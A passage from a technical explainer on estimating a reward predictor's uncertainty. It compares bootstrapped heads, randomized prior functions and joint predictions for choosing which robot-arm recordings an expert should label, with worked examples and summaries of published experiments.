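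A weak member harms disagreement more than it harms a weighted average. Suppose one reward predictor has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The error of their equal average has a standard deviation of 0.16, which is worse than the better predictor alone, but weights of 0.9 and 0.1 reduce it to 0.095. The gap between the two scores still comes mostly from the weaker predictor's mistakes. The squared gap has a correlation of only 0.1 with the better predictor's squared error, compared with 0.5 if both predictors had a standard deviation of 0.1. Adding a bad backbone therefore increases disagreement but makes it a worse guide to where the good backbone is wrong.

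Separately pretrained members are expensive, so ensembles of them also tend to be small. In a simulation, Banerjee and colleagues gave a learner noisy rewards and an estimate of each reward's variance from a small ensemble, then measured how often training left the learner worse than when it started. This happened 3.4% of the time when the learner ignored the variance. Using an estimate from three members raised the rate to 5.2%, while five members lowered it to 2.3% and ten to 1.3%. The simulation had no shared error, which favours ensembles of any size, so a laboratory with three separately pretrained members should be careful about treating their disagreement as a precise number.

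A laboratory that can download several suitable backbones can build a diverse ensemble with the least computation by freezing them all and training one penalised linear head on each. More such heads on the same backbone would add nothing, because they would all reach the same solution. Suppose the heads on three backbones score a soft-block recording 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. Their disagreement is about 0.25, whereas fully trained heads on the first backbone alone would all give 0.8, with no disagreement. The laboratory would still need some held-out labels to check that the three heads are about equally accurate. Ten labels could be enough to identify a backbone that is useless for the task, but not one that is moderately worse than the others.

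## Bootstrapped heads: resampling the labelled episodes

The laboratory can make heads on one backbone differ by weighting the labelled episodes differently for each head, which gives each a slightly different loss. This is a form of the bootstrap, a statistical method for estimating how much a result would have varied with different data. Ideally, the expert would label many new sets of 50 recordings, and the laboratory would train a head on each. The bootstrap instead treats the available sample as the whole population and draws new datasets from it. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) explains that the results centre on the original estimate, so they indicate how uncertain it is but don't make it more accurate.

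### Training heads on weighted episodes

The procedure has four steps:

1. For each head $m$ and labelled episode $i$, draw a random episode weight $w_{i,m}$ that is never negative and averages 1.
2. Start each head from its own random parameters.
3. Train head $m$ on the weighted loss below, keeping its episode weights fixed throughout.
4. Score the unlabelled recordings with every head and take the standard deviation.

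$$L_m(\theta_m)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_{i,m}\bigl(r_{\theta_m}(\tau_i)-y_i\bigr)^2+\lambda\lVert\theta_m\rVert^2$$

If the labels are comparisons, each comparison's weight multiplies its term in the Bradley-Terry loss. The weights have to stay fixed during training because weights redrawn on every pass through the data would average out to 1, and all the heads would train on nearly the same loss.

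Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, used this design for agents that learn to play games. Ten heads shared one network, and each trained on its own random subset of the episodes. Sharing the network kept the ensemble only about 20% slower than a single agent, but made the heads less diverse. On Atari games, the share of the data that each head received made little difference, so they eventually gave every head all of it. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) later reported that performance fell when each head received 75% of the data.

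Each head in those agents learned partly from its own predictions of future reward, so small initial differences between heads could grow during training. Reward heads lack this source of diversity because they all fit the same expert scores, so the Atari results are weak evidence that a laboratory can skip the resampling.

### Three ways to draw the weights

In sampling with replacement, the laboratory draws 50 times from its 50 episodes, and an episode's weight is the number of times it comes up. With 0-or-2 weights, which Gleave and Irving used, the laboratory tosses a coin for each episode to decide whether to leave it out of the head's training or count it twice. For Dirichlet weights, the laboratory draws 50 numbers from an exponential distribution and divides each by their average, so every weight is above zero.

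| Weights | Average number of episodes a head trains on, out of 50 | Chance that a head omits a particular episode |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling with replacement | 32 | 0.36 |
| 0 or 2 | 25 | 0.50 |
| Dirichlet | 50 | 0 |

The weights have a standard deviation close to 1 in all three schemes, so a simple average of the 50 scores would vary by about the same amount under each. But for a neural network, omitting an episode may matter much more than giving it a low weight. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained every member on the full dataset partly because sampling with replacement leaves a network with only about 63% of the distinct examples. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) tested whether the missing examples or the duplicates lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on 31,500 distinct images, about 63% of the total, lost about as much accuracy as networks trained on resampled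 data, which suggests that the missing examples are the main problem.

Dirichlet weights avoid that problem, but they can fail to produce disagreement. Suppose linear heads with 2,048 features are trained on 50 labels, with no penalty and the same starting parameters. They can normally fit all 50 scores exactly, and an exact fit has zero loss whatever the episode weights are. Gradient descent then takes all the heads to the same solution. Omitting episodes would still produce different heads.

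With a penalty, the weights do affect the predictions. Suppose an episode has a score of 1 and a feature vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to all the others. If the penalty has strength $\lambda$ relative to that episode's squared error, a head that gives the episode weight $w$ predicts $w/(w+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.1$, weights of 0.5 and 2 lead to predictions of 0.83 and 0.95. With $\lambda=0.001$, both predictions are above 0.99. The laboratory could therefore change how much the heads disagree by changing the penalty, just as it could with plain heads by changing when it stops training.

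### Whole episodes, not single steps

If the laboratory resampled individual steps, all the heads would train on almost the same information, even if the expert had scored every step. With 50 episodes of 400 steps each, it would draw 20,000 steps with replacement for each head. Each head would then get about 63% of the frames from every episode, and the frames it missed would be nearly identical to neighbouring frames it had.

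In the extreme case, all 400 steps in an episode have the same reward. If rewards vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 50 episodes has a standard error of $0.3/\sqrt{50}\approx0.042$. Resampling steps would give $0.3/\sqrt{20{,}000}\approx0.002$, which is 20 times too small.

Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this failure in *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*, on the related problem of estimating one controller's performance from recordings of another. In a toy environment called Cliff Walking, they found the true distribution of the estimation error by simulation and compared it with 10,000 bootstrap estimates. Resampling whole episodes reproduced the distribution closely, while resampling steps gave a highly irregular and incorrect one.

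*Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats the episode as the unit. For small datasets, it proposes an alternative that uses a fitted model of the environment to reduce the variance of the bootstrap. Doing the same for reward labels would require a model of how the expert scores recordings, which is what the laboratory is trying to learn.

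The general rule is to resample the way the data were sampled. If the expert labelled two recordings of each of 25 objects, resampling within each pair would preserve the balance between objects, but it would shrink the spread to $\sqrt{1/2}$, or about 0.71, of its correct size. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* describes the same problem in a British government survey of welfare fraud with two people in each group.

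### Ten labelled episodes and one failure

Suppose the laboratory has only ten labelled episodes, nine successes and one failure in which the arm knocks the box over. Sampling with replacement leaves the failure out of a head's training data with probability $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$, and 0-or-2 weights leave it out with probability 0.5. Dirichlet weights include the failure in every head's training data, but for about 9% of heads its weight is less than a tenth of the average.

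Suppose the arm knocks the box over in much the same way in an unlabelled recording, whose true reward is 0.1. Heads trained on the failure score it 0.1, and the others score it 0.9.

| Weights | Expected mean score | Expected error of the mean | Typical disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling with replacement | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The disagreement correctly indicates that only one labelled episode shows this kind of failure. But the resampling also caused the error, because a head trained on all ten episodes would have scored the recording correctly. The laboratory could avoid the error by training one more head on all ten episodes, taking the score from that head, and using the resampled heads only to measure disagreement.

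In a small ensemble, resampling can by chance produce no disagreement about the failure. This happens when all the heads include it or all omit it. The probability of this is 1 in 16 with five heads and 0-or-2 weights.

If none of the ten labelled episodes is a failure, every resampled dataset consists entirely of successes. The heads can still disagree because of their random starting parameters, but resampling adds no uncertainty about failures. The bootstrap estimate of the failure rate is zero with zero spread, even though ten successes are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 26% at the 95% confidence level. *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2020) proves that the bootstrap is valid for off-policy evaluation given enough data and coverage of the possible situations, and notes that real datasets often don't meet these conditions.

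Resampling is even more limited with penalised linear heads, because each head's parameters are a weighted sum of the labelled feature vectors, whatever the episode weights. If a feature that detects squashing is zero in all the wooden-block recordings, every head gives it a coefficient of zero, so resampling can't make the heads disagree about squashing itself.

Osband and Van Roy (2015), in *Bootstrapped Thompson Sampling and Deep Exploration*, gave a simple example of the harm this limitation can do. A learner chooses repeatedly between two options, A and B. A always gives a reward of 0.01. B gives a reward of 1 on 2% of tries and nothing otherwise, so its average reward of 0.02 is higher. After one try of each, there is a 98% chance that the learner has received 0.01 from A and nothing from B. Every resample of B's single outcome is then zero, so the learner chooses A forever.

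To fix this, they added two invented outcomes before each resampling, one for each option, drawn at random between 0 and 1. This could lead the learner to try B again. Three resampling methods performed similarly, but adding the invented data made a large difference. The laboratory could do something similar by giving each head a few unlabelled recordings with random scores. The ratio of invented to real labels would control how much uncertainty this adds, but the laboratory would have to choose that ratio without using the labels.

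### Other costs of small samples

With three labelled episodes and 0-or-2 weights, one head in eight has no data. A larger dataset can have the same problem with an important but rare kind of episode. If only three of 50 labelled episodes show soft blocks, one head in eight trains without any of those three. Sampling the 50 episodes with replacement lowers the proportion to about 4.5%.

The bootstrap also tends to understate uncertainty in small samples. For an average of $n$ scores, its spread is too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$, or about 5% with 10 labels and 1% with 50. Confidence intervals are affected more, because the usual method also does not account for uncertainty about the spread itself. According to *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, an interval that should miss the true average 5% of the time misses it about 15% of the time with 5 observations, 10% with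 10 and 6% with 40, even when the data follow a normal distribution.

These figures suggest that 50 labels are nearly enough for a single average. But a head has hundreds or thousands of parameters, and its score for an unusual recording may depend on two or three labels. Training more heads doesn't help with this, since they all draw on the same 50 labels.

### Seeds and resampling on four tasks

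In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates measured how much of an ensemble's uncertainty comes from resampling and how much from random seeds. They drew several sets of Dirichlet weights and trained several networks with different seeds on each set. For a yes-or-no label, let $p_{b,s}$ be the probability predicted by the network with weights $b$ and seed $s$, $\bar p_b$ the average over seeds and $\bar p$ the average over everything. With $B$ sets of weights, $S$ seeds for each and entropy $H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, the total uncertainty is

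$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)-\frac1B\sum_{b}H(\bar p_b)}_{\text{resampling}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac1B\sum_{b}\Bigl(H(\bar p_b)-\frac1S\sum_{s}H(p_{b,s})\Bigr)}_{\text{seeds}}$$

Variance splits in the same way and is easier to work out by hand. Suppose two networks trained with one set of weights predict 0.6 and 0.8, and two trained with another set predict 0.5 and 0.7. The averages for the two sets are 0.7 and 0.6, so the variance from resampling is 0.0025. This is a quarter of the variance from seeds, which is 0.01 within each set.

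Jain and Bates also trained a plain ensemble on the full data for each task. The ratios in this table are slopes of fitted lines.

| Task | Training examples | Resampling relative to seeds | Plain ensemble relative to seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| Photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 1.28 million | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Skin lesions, benign or malignant (ISIC) | 900 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
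| News topics (AG News) | 120,000 | 0.42 | 0.88 |

Seeds contributed more to the uncertainty than resampling did on every task. The plain ensemble ranked test examples in nearly the same order as the seed component, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.96. Jain and Bates conclude that plain ensembles work because they capture the larger part of the uncertainty.

The skin-lesion test is closest to the laboratory's situation. It used two-layer heads on 2,048 features from a frozen backbone, with ten seeds for each resampled dataset. The sum of the two components is 1.55 times the seed component, compared with 0.83 times for the plain ensemble. Since this measure of uncertainty is roughly proportional to variance when there are many labels, resampling might raise the standard deviation by about a third ($\sqrt{1.55/0.83}\approx1.37$). That correction would be useful, but too small to raise a disagreement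 of 0.1 to the 0.3 needed to match the shared error in the soft-block example.

The experiment may understate the effect of resampling. Dirichlet weights should have little effect on a network that can fit all its training labels, which might help explain why the ratio was lowest on CIFAR-10, a dataset that modern networks can fit almost perfectly. In an artificial example from Jiménez and colleagues, a plain ensemble greatly underestimated how much predictions vary between datasets, which also suggests that resampling can matter more than it did in this experiment.

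Jain and Bates suggest that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data. This is probably true of the first few members. But averaging ten members cuts the variance from seeds to about a tenth and doesn't reduce the variance from having one particular dataset. On the skin images, that would leave roughly 0.1 from seeds and 0.55 from the data, so more labels would then reduce uncertainty more than more members would.

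They also prove that the bootstrap estimate approaches the exact Bayesian one as the number of labels grows, assuming that the model can represent the truth and that the data determine its parameters uniquely. They acknowledge that the result may be a weak guide with few labels and that the assumptions are doubtful for neural networks. All the heads in the skin-lesion test share one backbone, so neither component includes errors from the backbone's features.

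### The dispute over whether resampling helps

In *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) tested the common explanation that resampling performs poorly because each network gets fewer distinct examples. Even after they adjusted for this, bootstrapped ensembles did no better than simpler methods. Nixon et al. question whether randomizing the data is a useful source of uncertainty in deep learning.

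Dwaracherla and colleagues object that this work used small ensembles, problems with little label noise, and a measure applied to one input at a time. A laboratory choosing what to label next needs to distinguish ignorance about soft blocks from noise in the labels, and only a joint prediction can do that. For example, if half the heads are sure that two similar soft-block recordings are both successes and the other half are sure that both are failures, the predicted probability of success is 0.5 for each recording and also 0.5 for both together. If every head instead gives each recording a probability of 0.5, the prediction for each is the same, but the probability that both succeed is 0.25.

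Their Theorem 1 concerns linear regression with an ensemble that has randomized prior functions (fixed random functions, one added to each member's output) but no resampling. It applies to ensembles whose average prediction is correct in the Bayesian sense. The theorem shows that if the labels are more informative about some directions in feature space than others, relative to the noise, no prior scale gives the ensemble the correct uncertainty in every direction.

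Without resampling, the ensemble exaggerates how much uncertainty differs between directions. If the correct standard deviations in two directions are 0.1 and 0.4, the ensemble's will be proportional to their squares, 0.01 and 0.16, so their ratio will be 16 instead of 4. Resampling, which in this analysis means adding random noise to each head's labels, can correct the proportions. It is unnecessary if the noise already in the labels is the same everywhere and the features vary equally in all directions, or if the labels have almost no noise.

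The experiments mostly fit the theory. On artificial yes-or-no problems, Dwaracherla and colleagues flipped 25% of the positive training labels to negative, so that some inputs had much noisier labels than others. Adding 0-or-2 weights to an ensemble of 100 networks with prior functions significantly improved its joint predictions, but not its predictions for single inputs.

Dwaracherla and colleagues then used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and gave wrong labels to 25% of the images in five of the ten classes. Training each of ten networks on a random 75% or 90% of the examples improved joint predictions. Using 90% also improved single predictions. Without the wrong labels, resampling didn't improve on well-tuned prior functions, and 0-or-2 weights made both kinds of prediction worse. They suspect that this was because the ensemble was small and the labels had little noise.

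Network size may also explain part of the conflict. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* examined nearly 600 ensembles of image and other classifiers and found that sacrificing individual accuracy for diversity can help small networks but harm large ones. A head on a frozen backbone is a small model, so the poor results for large networks may not apply to it.

Expert rewards probably resemble the flipped-label problems more than clean image classification. Labels are probably noisier for some recordings, such as those of a block on the rim of the box, than for others, as they were in Gleave and Irving's comparisons of summaries. Features from a pretrained backbone also tend to vary much more in some directions than in others, which is enough for the theorem to apply even when the noise is constant.

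The expected gain from resampling with 50 labels is still small. On the artificial problems with ten input dimensions, resampling helped mainly when the training set was not too small, because the prior functions determine most of the uncertainty when there are very few labels. Gleave and Irving found no significant gain on text summaries.

The laboratory may have a better reason to resample, which is that it has too few labels to tune anything else. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that resampling did not improve on prior functions alone when they tuned each ensemble separately for each artificial problem, without flipped labels. But the ensemble that combined resampling with prior functions did best when they had to use one setting for all the problems.

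## Randomized prior functions

If no labelled recording shows a soft block, resampling the labels gives no sign that squashing might matter. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued that an agent needs some uncertainty that does not come from its data. Otherwise, an agent that has only received zero reward may learn to predict zero everywhere and have no reason to try anything new.

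They illustrated this with eleven evenly spaced points between −1 and 1. The target was 5 at the last point and 0 at the other ten. A plain ensemble of small networks fitted every point and had almost no disagreement anywhere. An ensemble trained on resampled points disagreed widely to the right of 1, because some members were trained without the point whose target was 5. To the left of −1 it hardly disagreed, because every target nearby was 0.

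Osband and Van Roy added invented outcomes to their two-option problem as an early remedy. Randomized prior functions do something similar for neural networks.

### The algorithm

Each member contains two networks. One is trainable. The other is the randomized prior function, which starts with random weights and keeps them. The member's score is a sum:

$$r_m(\tau)=g_m(\tau)+\beta\,p_m(\tau)$$

Here $g_m$ is the trainable network, $p_m$ the fixed one and $\beta$ the prior scale. Training a member takes four steps:

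1. Draw random starting weights for $g_m$.
2. Perturb the labels, by adding random noise to them or by resampling the episodes.
3. Draw a random network $p_m$ and freeze it.
4. Train $g_m$ so that the sum, and not $g_m$ alone, fits the perturbed labels.

Without the perturbation, every member is trained to match the expert's score, which might be 0.8 for a wooden-block recording. If one member's prior function contributes −0.4, its trainable network learns to output 1.2. If another's contributes 0.3, its trainable network learns to output 0.5. Both members then score the recording 0.8. Soft-block recordings have no labels, so training doesn't force the trainable networks to cancel the prior functions there, and the members' scores differ.

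Osband and colleagues tested this on a family of toy problems in which an agent moves down a grid, stepping left or right at each row. Each step to the right carries a small penalty, and only an agent that goes right every time reaches the reward in the corner. With random exploration, the number of attempts needed doubles with each extra row. With 20 ensemble members and grids of up to 60 rows, resampling alone beat random exploration but failed on the larger grids. With prior functions added, the number of attempts grew only roughly as the cube of the grid size. The results show that prior functions produced disagreement where resampling produced none, but because the experiments measured success at exploration, they don't show how closely disagreement matched error.

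### Exact uncertainty for linear heads

The method gives exactly the right answer for linear heads with normally distributed noise. Dwaracherla and colleagues state this as a proposition in their 2022 paper on ensembles.

Suppose the true reward is $w^*\cdot z$ for an episode with features $z$. Before seeing any labels, the laboratory believes that each weight in $w^*$ is an independent normal draw with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_0^2$. Each label is the true reward plus normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Bayes' rule then gives a normal distribution over $w^*$, the posterior, with covariance $S$ and mean $\mu$:

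$$S=\Bigl(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i z_iz_i^{\top}+\frac{1}{\sigma_0^2}I\Bigr)^{-1},\qquad \mu=S\,\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i z_iy_i$$

Now train member $m$ as follows. Draw a random weight vector $\tilde w_m$ from the same prior distribution, add fresh noise $e_{i,m}$ with variance $\sigma^2$ to every label, and minimise

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i\bigl(w\cdot z_i-y_i-e_{i,m}\bigr)^2+\frac{1}{2\sigma_0^2}\lVert w-\tilde w_m\rVert^2$$

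Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\hat w_m=S\Bigl(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i z_i(y_i+e_{i,m})+\frac{1}{\sigma_0^2}\tilde w_m\Bigr)$$

This is a fixed vector plus a weighted sum of normal draws, so it is normal. The draws average zero, so its mean is $\mu$. Its covariance is

$$S\Bigl(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^4}\sum_i z_iz_i^{\top}+\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^4}I\Bigr)S=S\,S^{-1}S=S$$

Each member is therefore an exact draw from the posterior. The result also holds if some labels are noisier than others, provided the loss weights each label by the inverse of its noise variance.

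The penalty in this proof pulls $w$ towards a random vector $\tilde w_m$, whereas the algorithm adds a fixed random function. For linear heads, these are equivalent. If we write $w=\tilde w_m+u$, the member's score becomes $\tilde w_m\cdot z+u\cdot z$, the sum of a fixed random part and a trained part, and the penalty pulls $u$ towards zero.

In this example, rewards can be any number, and there are two features, the first for a block in the box and the second for softness. The prior variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.25. The laboratory has four labels, all for wooden blocks in the box, so their feature vectors are $(1,0)$. The entry of $S^{-1}$ for the first feature is $4/0.25+1=17$, so the posterior variance is 1/17. For the second feature, the posterior variance is still 1, because that feature is 0 in all four labelled episodes.

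| Ensemble | Variance on the first feature | Variance on the second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Priors and label noise (exact posterior) | 1/17 ≈ 0.059 | 1 |
| Label noise only | 16/289 ≈ 0.055 | 0 |
| Priors only | 1/289 ≈ 0.003 | 1 |
| Neither, with the usual penalty | 0 | 0 |

The two middle rows add up to the first. Label noise accounts for 94% of the variance on the feature that the labels cover. On the other feature, all of the variance comes from the prior.

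Suppose the four labels average 0.85. One member draws prior weights of 0.5 and −1.2 and label noise that averages 0.1. Its weight on the first feature is $(16\times0.95+0.5)/17\approx0.92$, and its weight on softness stays at −1.2. Another member, with prior weights of −0.3 and 0.7 and average noise of −0.05, ends up with weights of about 0.74 and 0.7. The two members score a wooden block in the box at 0.92 and 0.74, but a soft one at −0.28 and 1.44.

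This method, shown in the third row, approaches a linear head with no penalty as the pull towards the random weights gets weaker. Such a head keeps its random starting weights wherever the labels don't constrain it. The advantage of an explicit prior is that each member's penalised loss has a single minimum, so the disagreement no longer depends on when the laboratory stops training.

### Choosing the prior scale

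Tripling the prior standard deviation, and loosening the penalty to match, raises the disagreement on softness from 1 to 3 but on the first feature only from 0.243 to 0.249. If the laboratory triples the random weights but forgets to change the penalty, the disagreement on softness is still 3, but on the first feature it rises to 0.294.

The laboratory can't use the labels to choose between 1 and 3, because the labels would be equally likely whatever the true weight on softness was. They would help only if the laboratory assumed that the reward depends about as strongly on softness as on features that the labels do cover. That assumption may be reasonable for the colour of the block, but not for something that experts strongly dislike.

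Researchers usually try several prior scales and keep the one that works best on the task. Osband and colleagues chose 10 for the grid problems. When they trained an agent to swing a pole upright, small scales led the agent to stay still, while the effect of large ones took longer to fade. Dwaracherla and colleagues tried scales from 1 to 30 in their image-classification experiments. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) uses 100 small networks with prior functions and resampling to plan which items to label, and describes the scale as a statement of prior belief about uncertainty. A laboratory with 50 labels can't compare scales precisely, and results on its held-out recordings would be weak evidence of how well a scale works on unfamiliar ones.

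The scale of the prior functions may not have to be very precise. Dwaracherla and colleagues tried scales from 3 to 300 on artificial yes-or-no problems with 100 input dimensions and little label noise. They found that performance was not very sensitive to the scale as long as it was in roughly the right range. A scale of zero, which is the plain ensemble, did badly, and with small training sets it came close to assigning each answer a probability of one half.

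The range of possible rewards gives a rough value for $\beta$ without any labels. Scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, and evenly spread scores have a standard deviation of 0.29. The laboratory could compute the prior functions alone on its unlabelled recordings and adjust $\beta$ until they differ by about 0.3 on a typical recording. If the labels are comparisons, it could instead check whether the implied preferences are believable. If unrelated answers have independent prior scores with a standard deviation of 1, a typical difference is 1.4, which gives a preference of about 80%. With a standard deviation of 10, a typical difference is 14, so nearly every preference would be certain.

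Omitting the label noise changes the best scale. Dwaracherla and colleagues show that, with constant noise and features that vary equally in all directions, priors alone can match the posterior if there are enough labels and the variance of the random weights is $1+n\sigma_0^2/\sigma^2$ times larger. With 50 labels, $\sigma_0=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.25$, this multiplies the scale by about 14. It also multiplies the disagreement on any feature that the labels missed by the same factor, so it is a bad idea when there are more features than labels.

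An alternative is to correct the uncertainty after training. *JUCAL* (2026), a method for classifiers, rescales epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty by separate factors, so one can grow while the other shrinks. Earlier methods used a single factor for both. But a factor fitted on labelled wooden-block recordings would mostly correct the disagreement of 0.24 on the first feature, and would then apply the same correction to soft blocks, where the choice between 1 and 3 is still unresolved.

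### Single and joint predictions

Prior functions often make no visible difference if researchers test predictions one at a time. A joint prediction gives the probability of a whole set of labels. For yes-or-no labels $y_1,\dots,y_k$ on $k$ recordings, an ensemble's joint prediction is

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_k)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\prod_{i=1}^{k}p_m(y_i\mid\tau_i)$$

The product is inside the average, so each member has to predict the whole set. As in the earlier example of two soft-block recordings, ensembles can match on single predictions and differ on joint ones, and the gap grows with the size of the set. *The Neural Testbed* (2021), a benchmark for joint predictions, illustrates this with two coins. One is fair, and the other always lands on the same side, but nobody knows which side. Ten heads in a row have probability 1 in 1,024 for the fair coin and 1 in 2 for the other.

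If the expert's view of squashing is consistent, soft blocks are like the second coin, and the laboratory would learn about all 300 soft-block recordings from one label. In the linear example, the ensemble's disagreement on a recording of a soft block in the box is 1.03. Once one such recording has a noisy label, the disagreement on all the others falls to 0.45, then to 0.33 after two labels and 0.16 after ten.

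A laboratory that sends the expert the ten recordings with the most disagreement could therefore waste most of its labels. Suppose some of the other recordings show a box with a lid, and the disagreement on these is 0.9 and unrelated to the disagreement on soft blocks. All ten labels would go to soft blocks, even though after the first one it would be better to label recordings with lids.

The members' scores contain the information needed to avoid this. Let $C_{jk}$ be the covariance across members between their scores on recordings $j$ and $k$. After choosing recording $i$, the laboratory can update every entry without waiting for the label:

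$$C_{jk}\leftarrow C_{jk}-\frac{C_{ji}C_{ik}}{C_{ii}+\sigma^2}$$

It then picks the recording with the largest remaining variance and repeats. For linear heads, this method is exact if the covariances are exact. But five members can represent at most four independent sources of disagreement, so choosing ten varied recordings this way takes at least eleven members, and preferably many more, because covariances estimated from a small ensemble are noisy.

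In *From Predictions to Decisions*, Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) show that a broad class of decisions needs accurate joint predictions, including those that involve choosing a combination of items. Choosing a batch of recordings to label is one such decision. If the laboratory only wants to lower the weight of doubtful recordings one by one, good predictions for single recordings may be enough.

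### Experiments on joint predictions

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared plain ensembles with ensembles that add prior functions, using 100 networks in each. Their artificial problems came from *The Neural Testbed*, which generates yes-or-no labels from a random network with two hidden layers. On problems with 100 input dimensions, no ensemble was statistically distinguishable from a single network on single predictions. On joint predictions, with each method tuned separately for each problem, the plain ensemble was somewhat better than a single network, and the ensemble with prior functions was much better than both.

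This test favours prior functions because they were random networks with the same architecture as the network that generated the labels. Apart from its scale, the labelling network was therefore like one more draw from the prior. An expert's view of squashed blocks may not resemble a draw from the prior at all.

CIFAR-10 is a fairer test because its labels don't come from a random network. The researchers trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or all 50,000 images, and used small random image networks as prior functions. The ensembles with and without priors again did about equally well on single predictions, both slightly better than one network. Adding priors clearly improved joint predictions, and the improvement was larger with fewer training images and with more ensemble members.

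The researchers' measure limits how far these results apply to the laboratory. Ten random photographs are almost unrelated, so even a good joint prediction for them would look like ten separate predictions. The researchers therefore drew two photographs at random and then drew ten times, with replacement, from that pair. An ensemble does well on this test if its members each commit to an answer but disagree about which one, and badly if every member hedges. The test shows that prior functions produce more of this kind of uncertainty, but not that they rank the photographs correctly by error.

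In their CIFAR-10 experiment with deliberately wrong labels, however, ten-member ensembles with prior functions were barely better than plain ones on joint predictions, even with the best prior scale. They suggest that the random image networks were ineffective with corrupted labels. The experiment also used all 50,000 images, and a prior should matter least when data is plentiful.

### Pulling each head towards its random start

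Reward predictors usually get their priors in the other form, as a penalty on the distance between a head's weights and its random starting weights. *RewardUQ* adds this term to each head's loss:

$$\frac{\lambda}{d}\,\lVert\theta_m-\theta_m^{\text{init}}\rVert^2$$

Here $d$ is the number of weights in a head. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) also trains several heads on a frozen language model and regularizes each towards its own initial weights to keep the heads diverse.

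This penalty and an added prior function are equivalent only for linear heads, and can behave very differently in deep networks. On the grid problems, Osband and colleagues found that pulling the weights towards their starting values gave little or no benefit at any penalty strength, while adding a prior function helped greatly. They suggest that the penalty has little control over a network's output because the network has so many weights. The penalised version also needs starting weights that both suit training and represent a belief about the reward, and these requirements can conflict. A separate prior function represents the belief instead, so the starting weights only need to suit training.

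In *RewardUQ*, the penalty was probably weak. In a head with 2,048 input features, the first-layer weights start with a standard deviation of about 0.03. If every weight in the head moved by that much, the penalty would add only 0.0009 to the loss, even with $\lambda=1$, the largest value tried. By comparison, a head that scores both answers equally has a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.69. Tuning set $\lambda$ to 0, which removes the penalty, for two of the ten backbones. But the heads could keep much of their random start even without the penalty, because training used no weight decay and only one pass through the data.

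Neither *RewardUQ* nor the language-model experiment described next compares the penalty with an added prior function. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) objects that prior functions require many networks plus a fixed partner for each, and proposes a single network instead. Those extra networks require a lot of computation when each is a whole model, but little when they are heads on a frozen backbone. Twenty heads of the size above with twenty prior functions would contain about 11 million weights, less than 2% of the smallest backbone in *RewardUQ*.

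### Ten heads on Gemini Nano

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, used such heads to decide which answers to show to raters. Their reward predictor is an epistemic neural network, which takes a random index along with the usual input. Each index value selects one reward function, so the amount the predicted reward varies across index values indicates how uncertain the network is. An ensemble is the simplest case, where the index selects a member.

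They put ten heads, each with two hidden layers of 128 units, on the frozen features of Gemini Nano, a small Google language model. A penalty pulled the heads' weights towards their random starting values. Its strength was inversely proportional to the number of labels, as it should be if the penalty represents a prior. They simulated noisy raters using an oracle reward built on the much larger Gemini Pro. Asking the same question twice produced the same answer with an average probability of about 0.62.

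For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 candidate answers, and the researchers compared several ways of choosing two to show the rater:

- at random, as is standard;
- by a single predictor's score, with some randomness (Boltzmann exploration);
- the pair on which the heads' predicted preferences varied most (infomax);
- the favourites of two randomly chosen heads (double Thompson sampling).

Double Thompson sampling did best. With about 3,000 comparisons, it performed as well as random pairs did with 30,000. Infomax, the rule closest to choosing labels by disagreement, did very well early on but later fell far behind, probably because it kept selecting answers that were uncertain but clearly poor. Using more than about ten heads did not noticeably improve performance.

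After 40,000 comparisons, the ten heads and a single reward predictor were about equally good at predicting individual comparisons, but the heads were much better at joint predictions. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10.

Gleave and Irving may have found no gain on text summaries because their procedure could choose only among 16 existing pairs, whereas Dwaracherla and colleagues' procedure made each choice from thousands of possible pairs of new answers. Gleave and Irving also measured accuracy on a fixed test set, while Dwaracherla and colleagues measured how often the simulated rater preferred the predictor's top-ranked answer out of 100 to an ordinary one. A predictor can get better at identifying the best answers without becoming much more accurate on average.

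The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the prior. The researchers didn't test ten heads without the pull towards the starting weights, and they tuned the scale of the heads' outputs over 0.1, 1 and 10 for best performance. The experiment also provides little evidence about training with 50 labels, which would fill less than two of its batches of 32 comparisons.

### What a prior on frozen features can express

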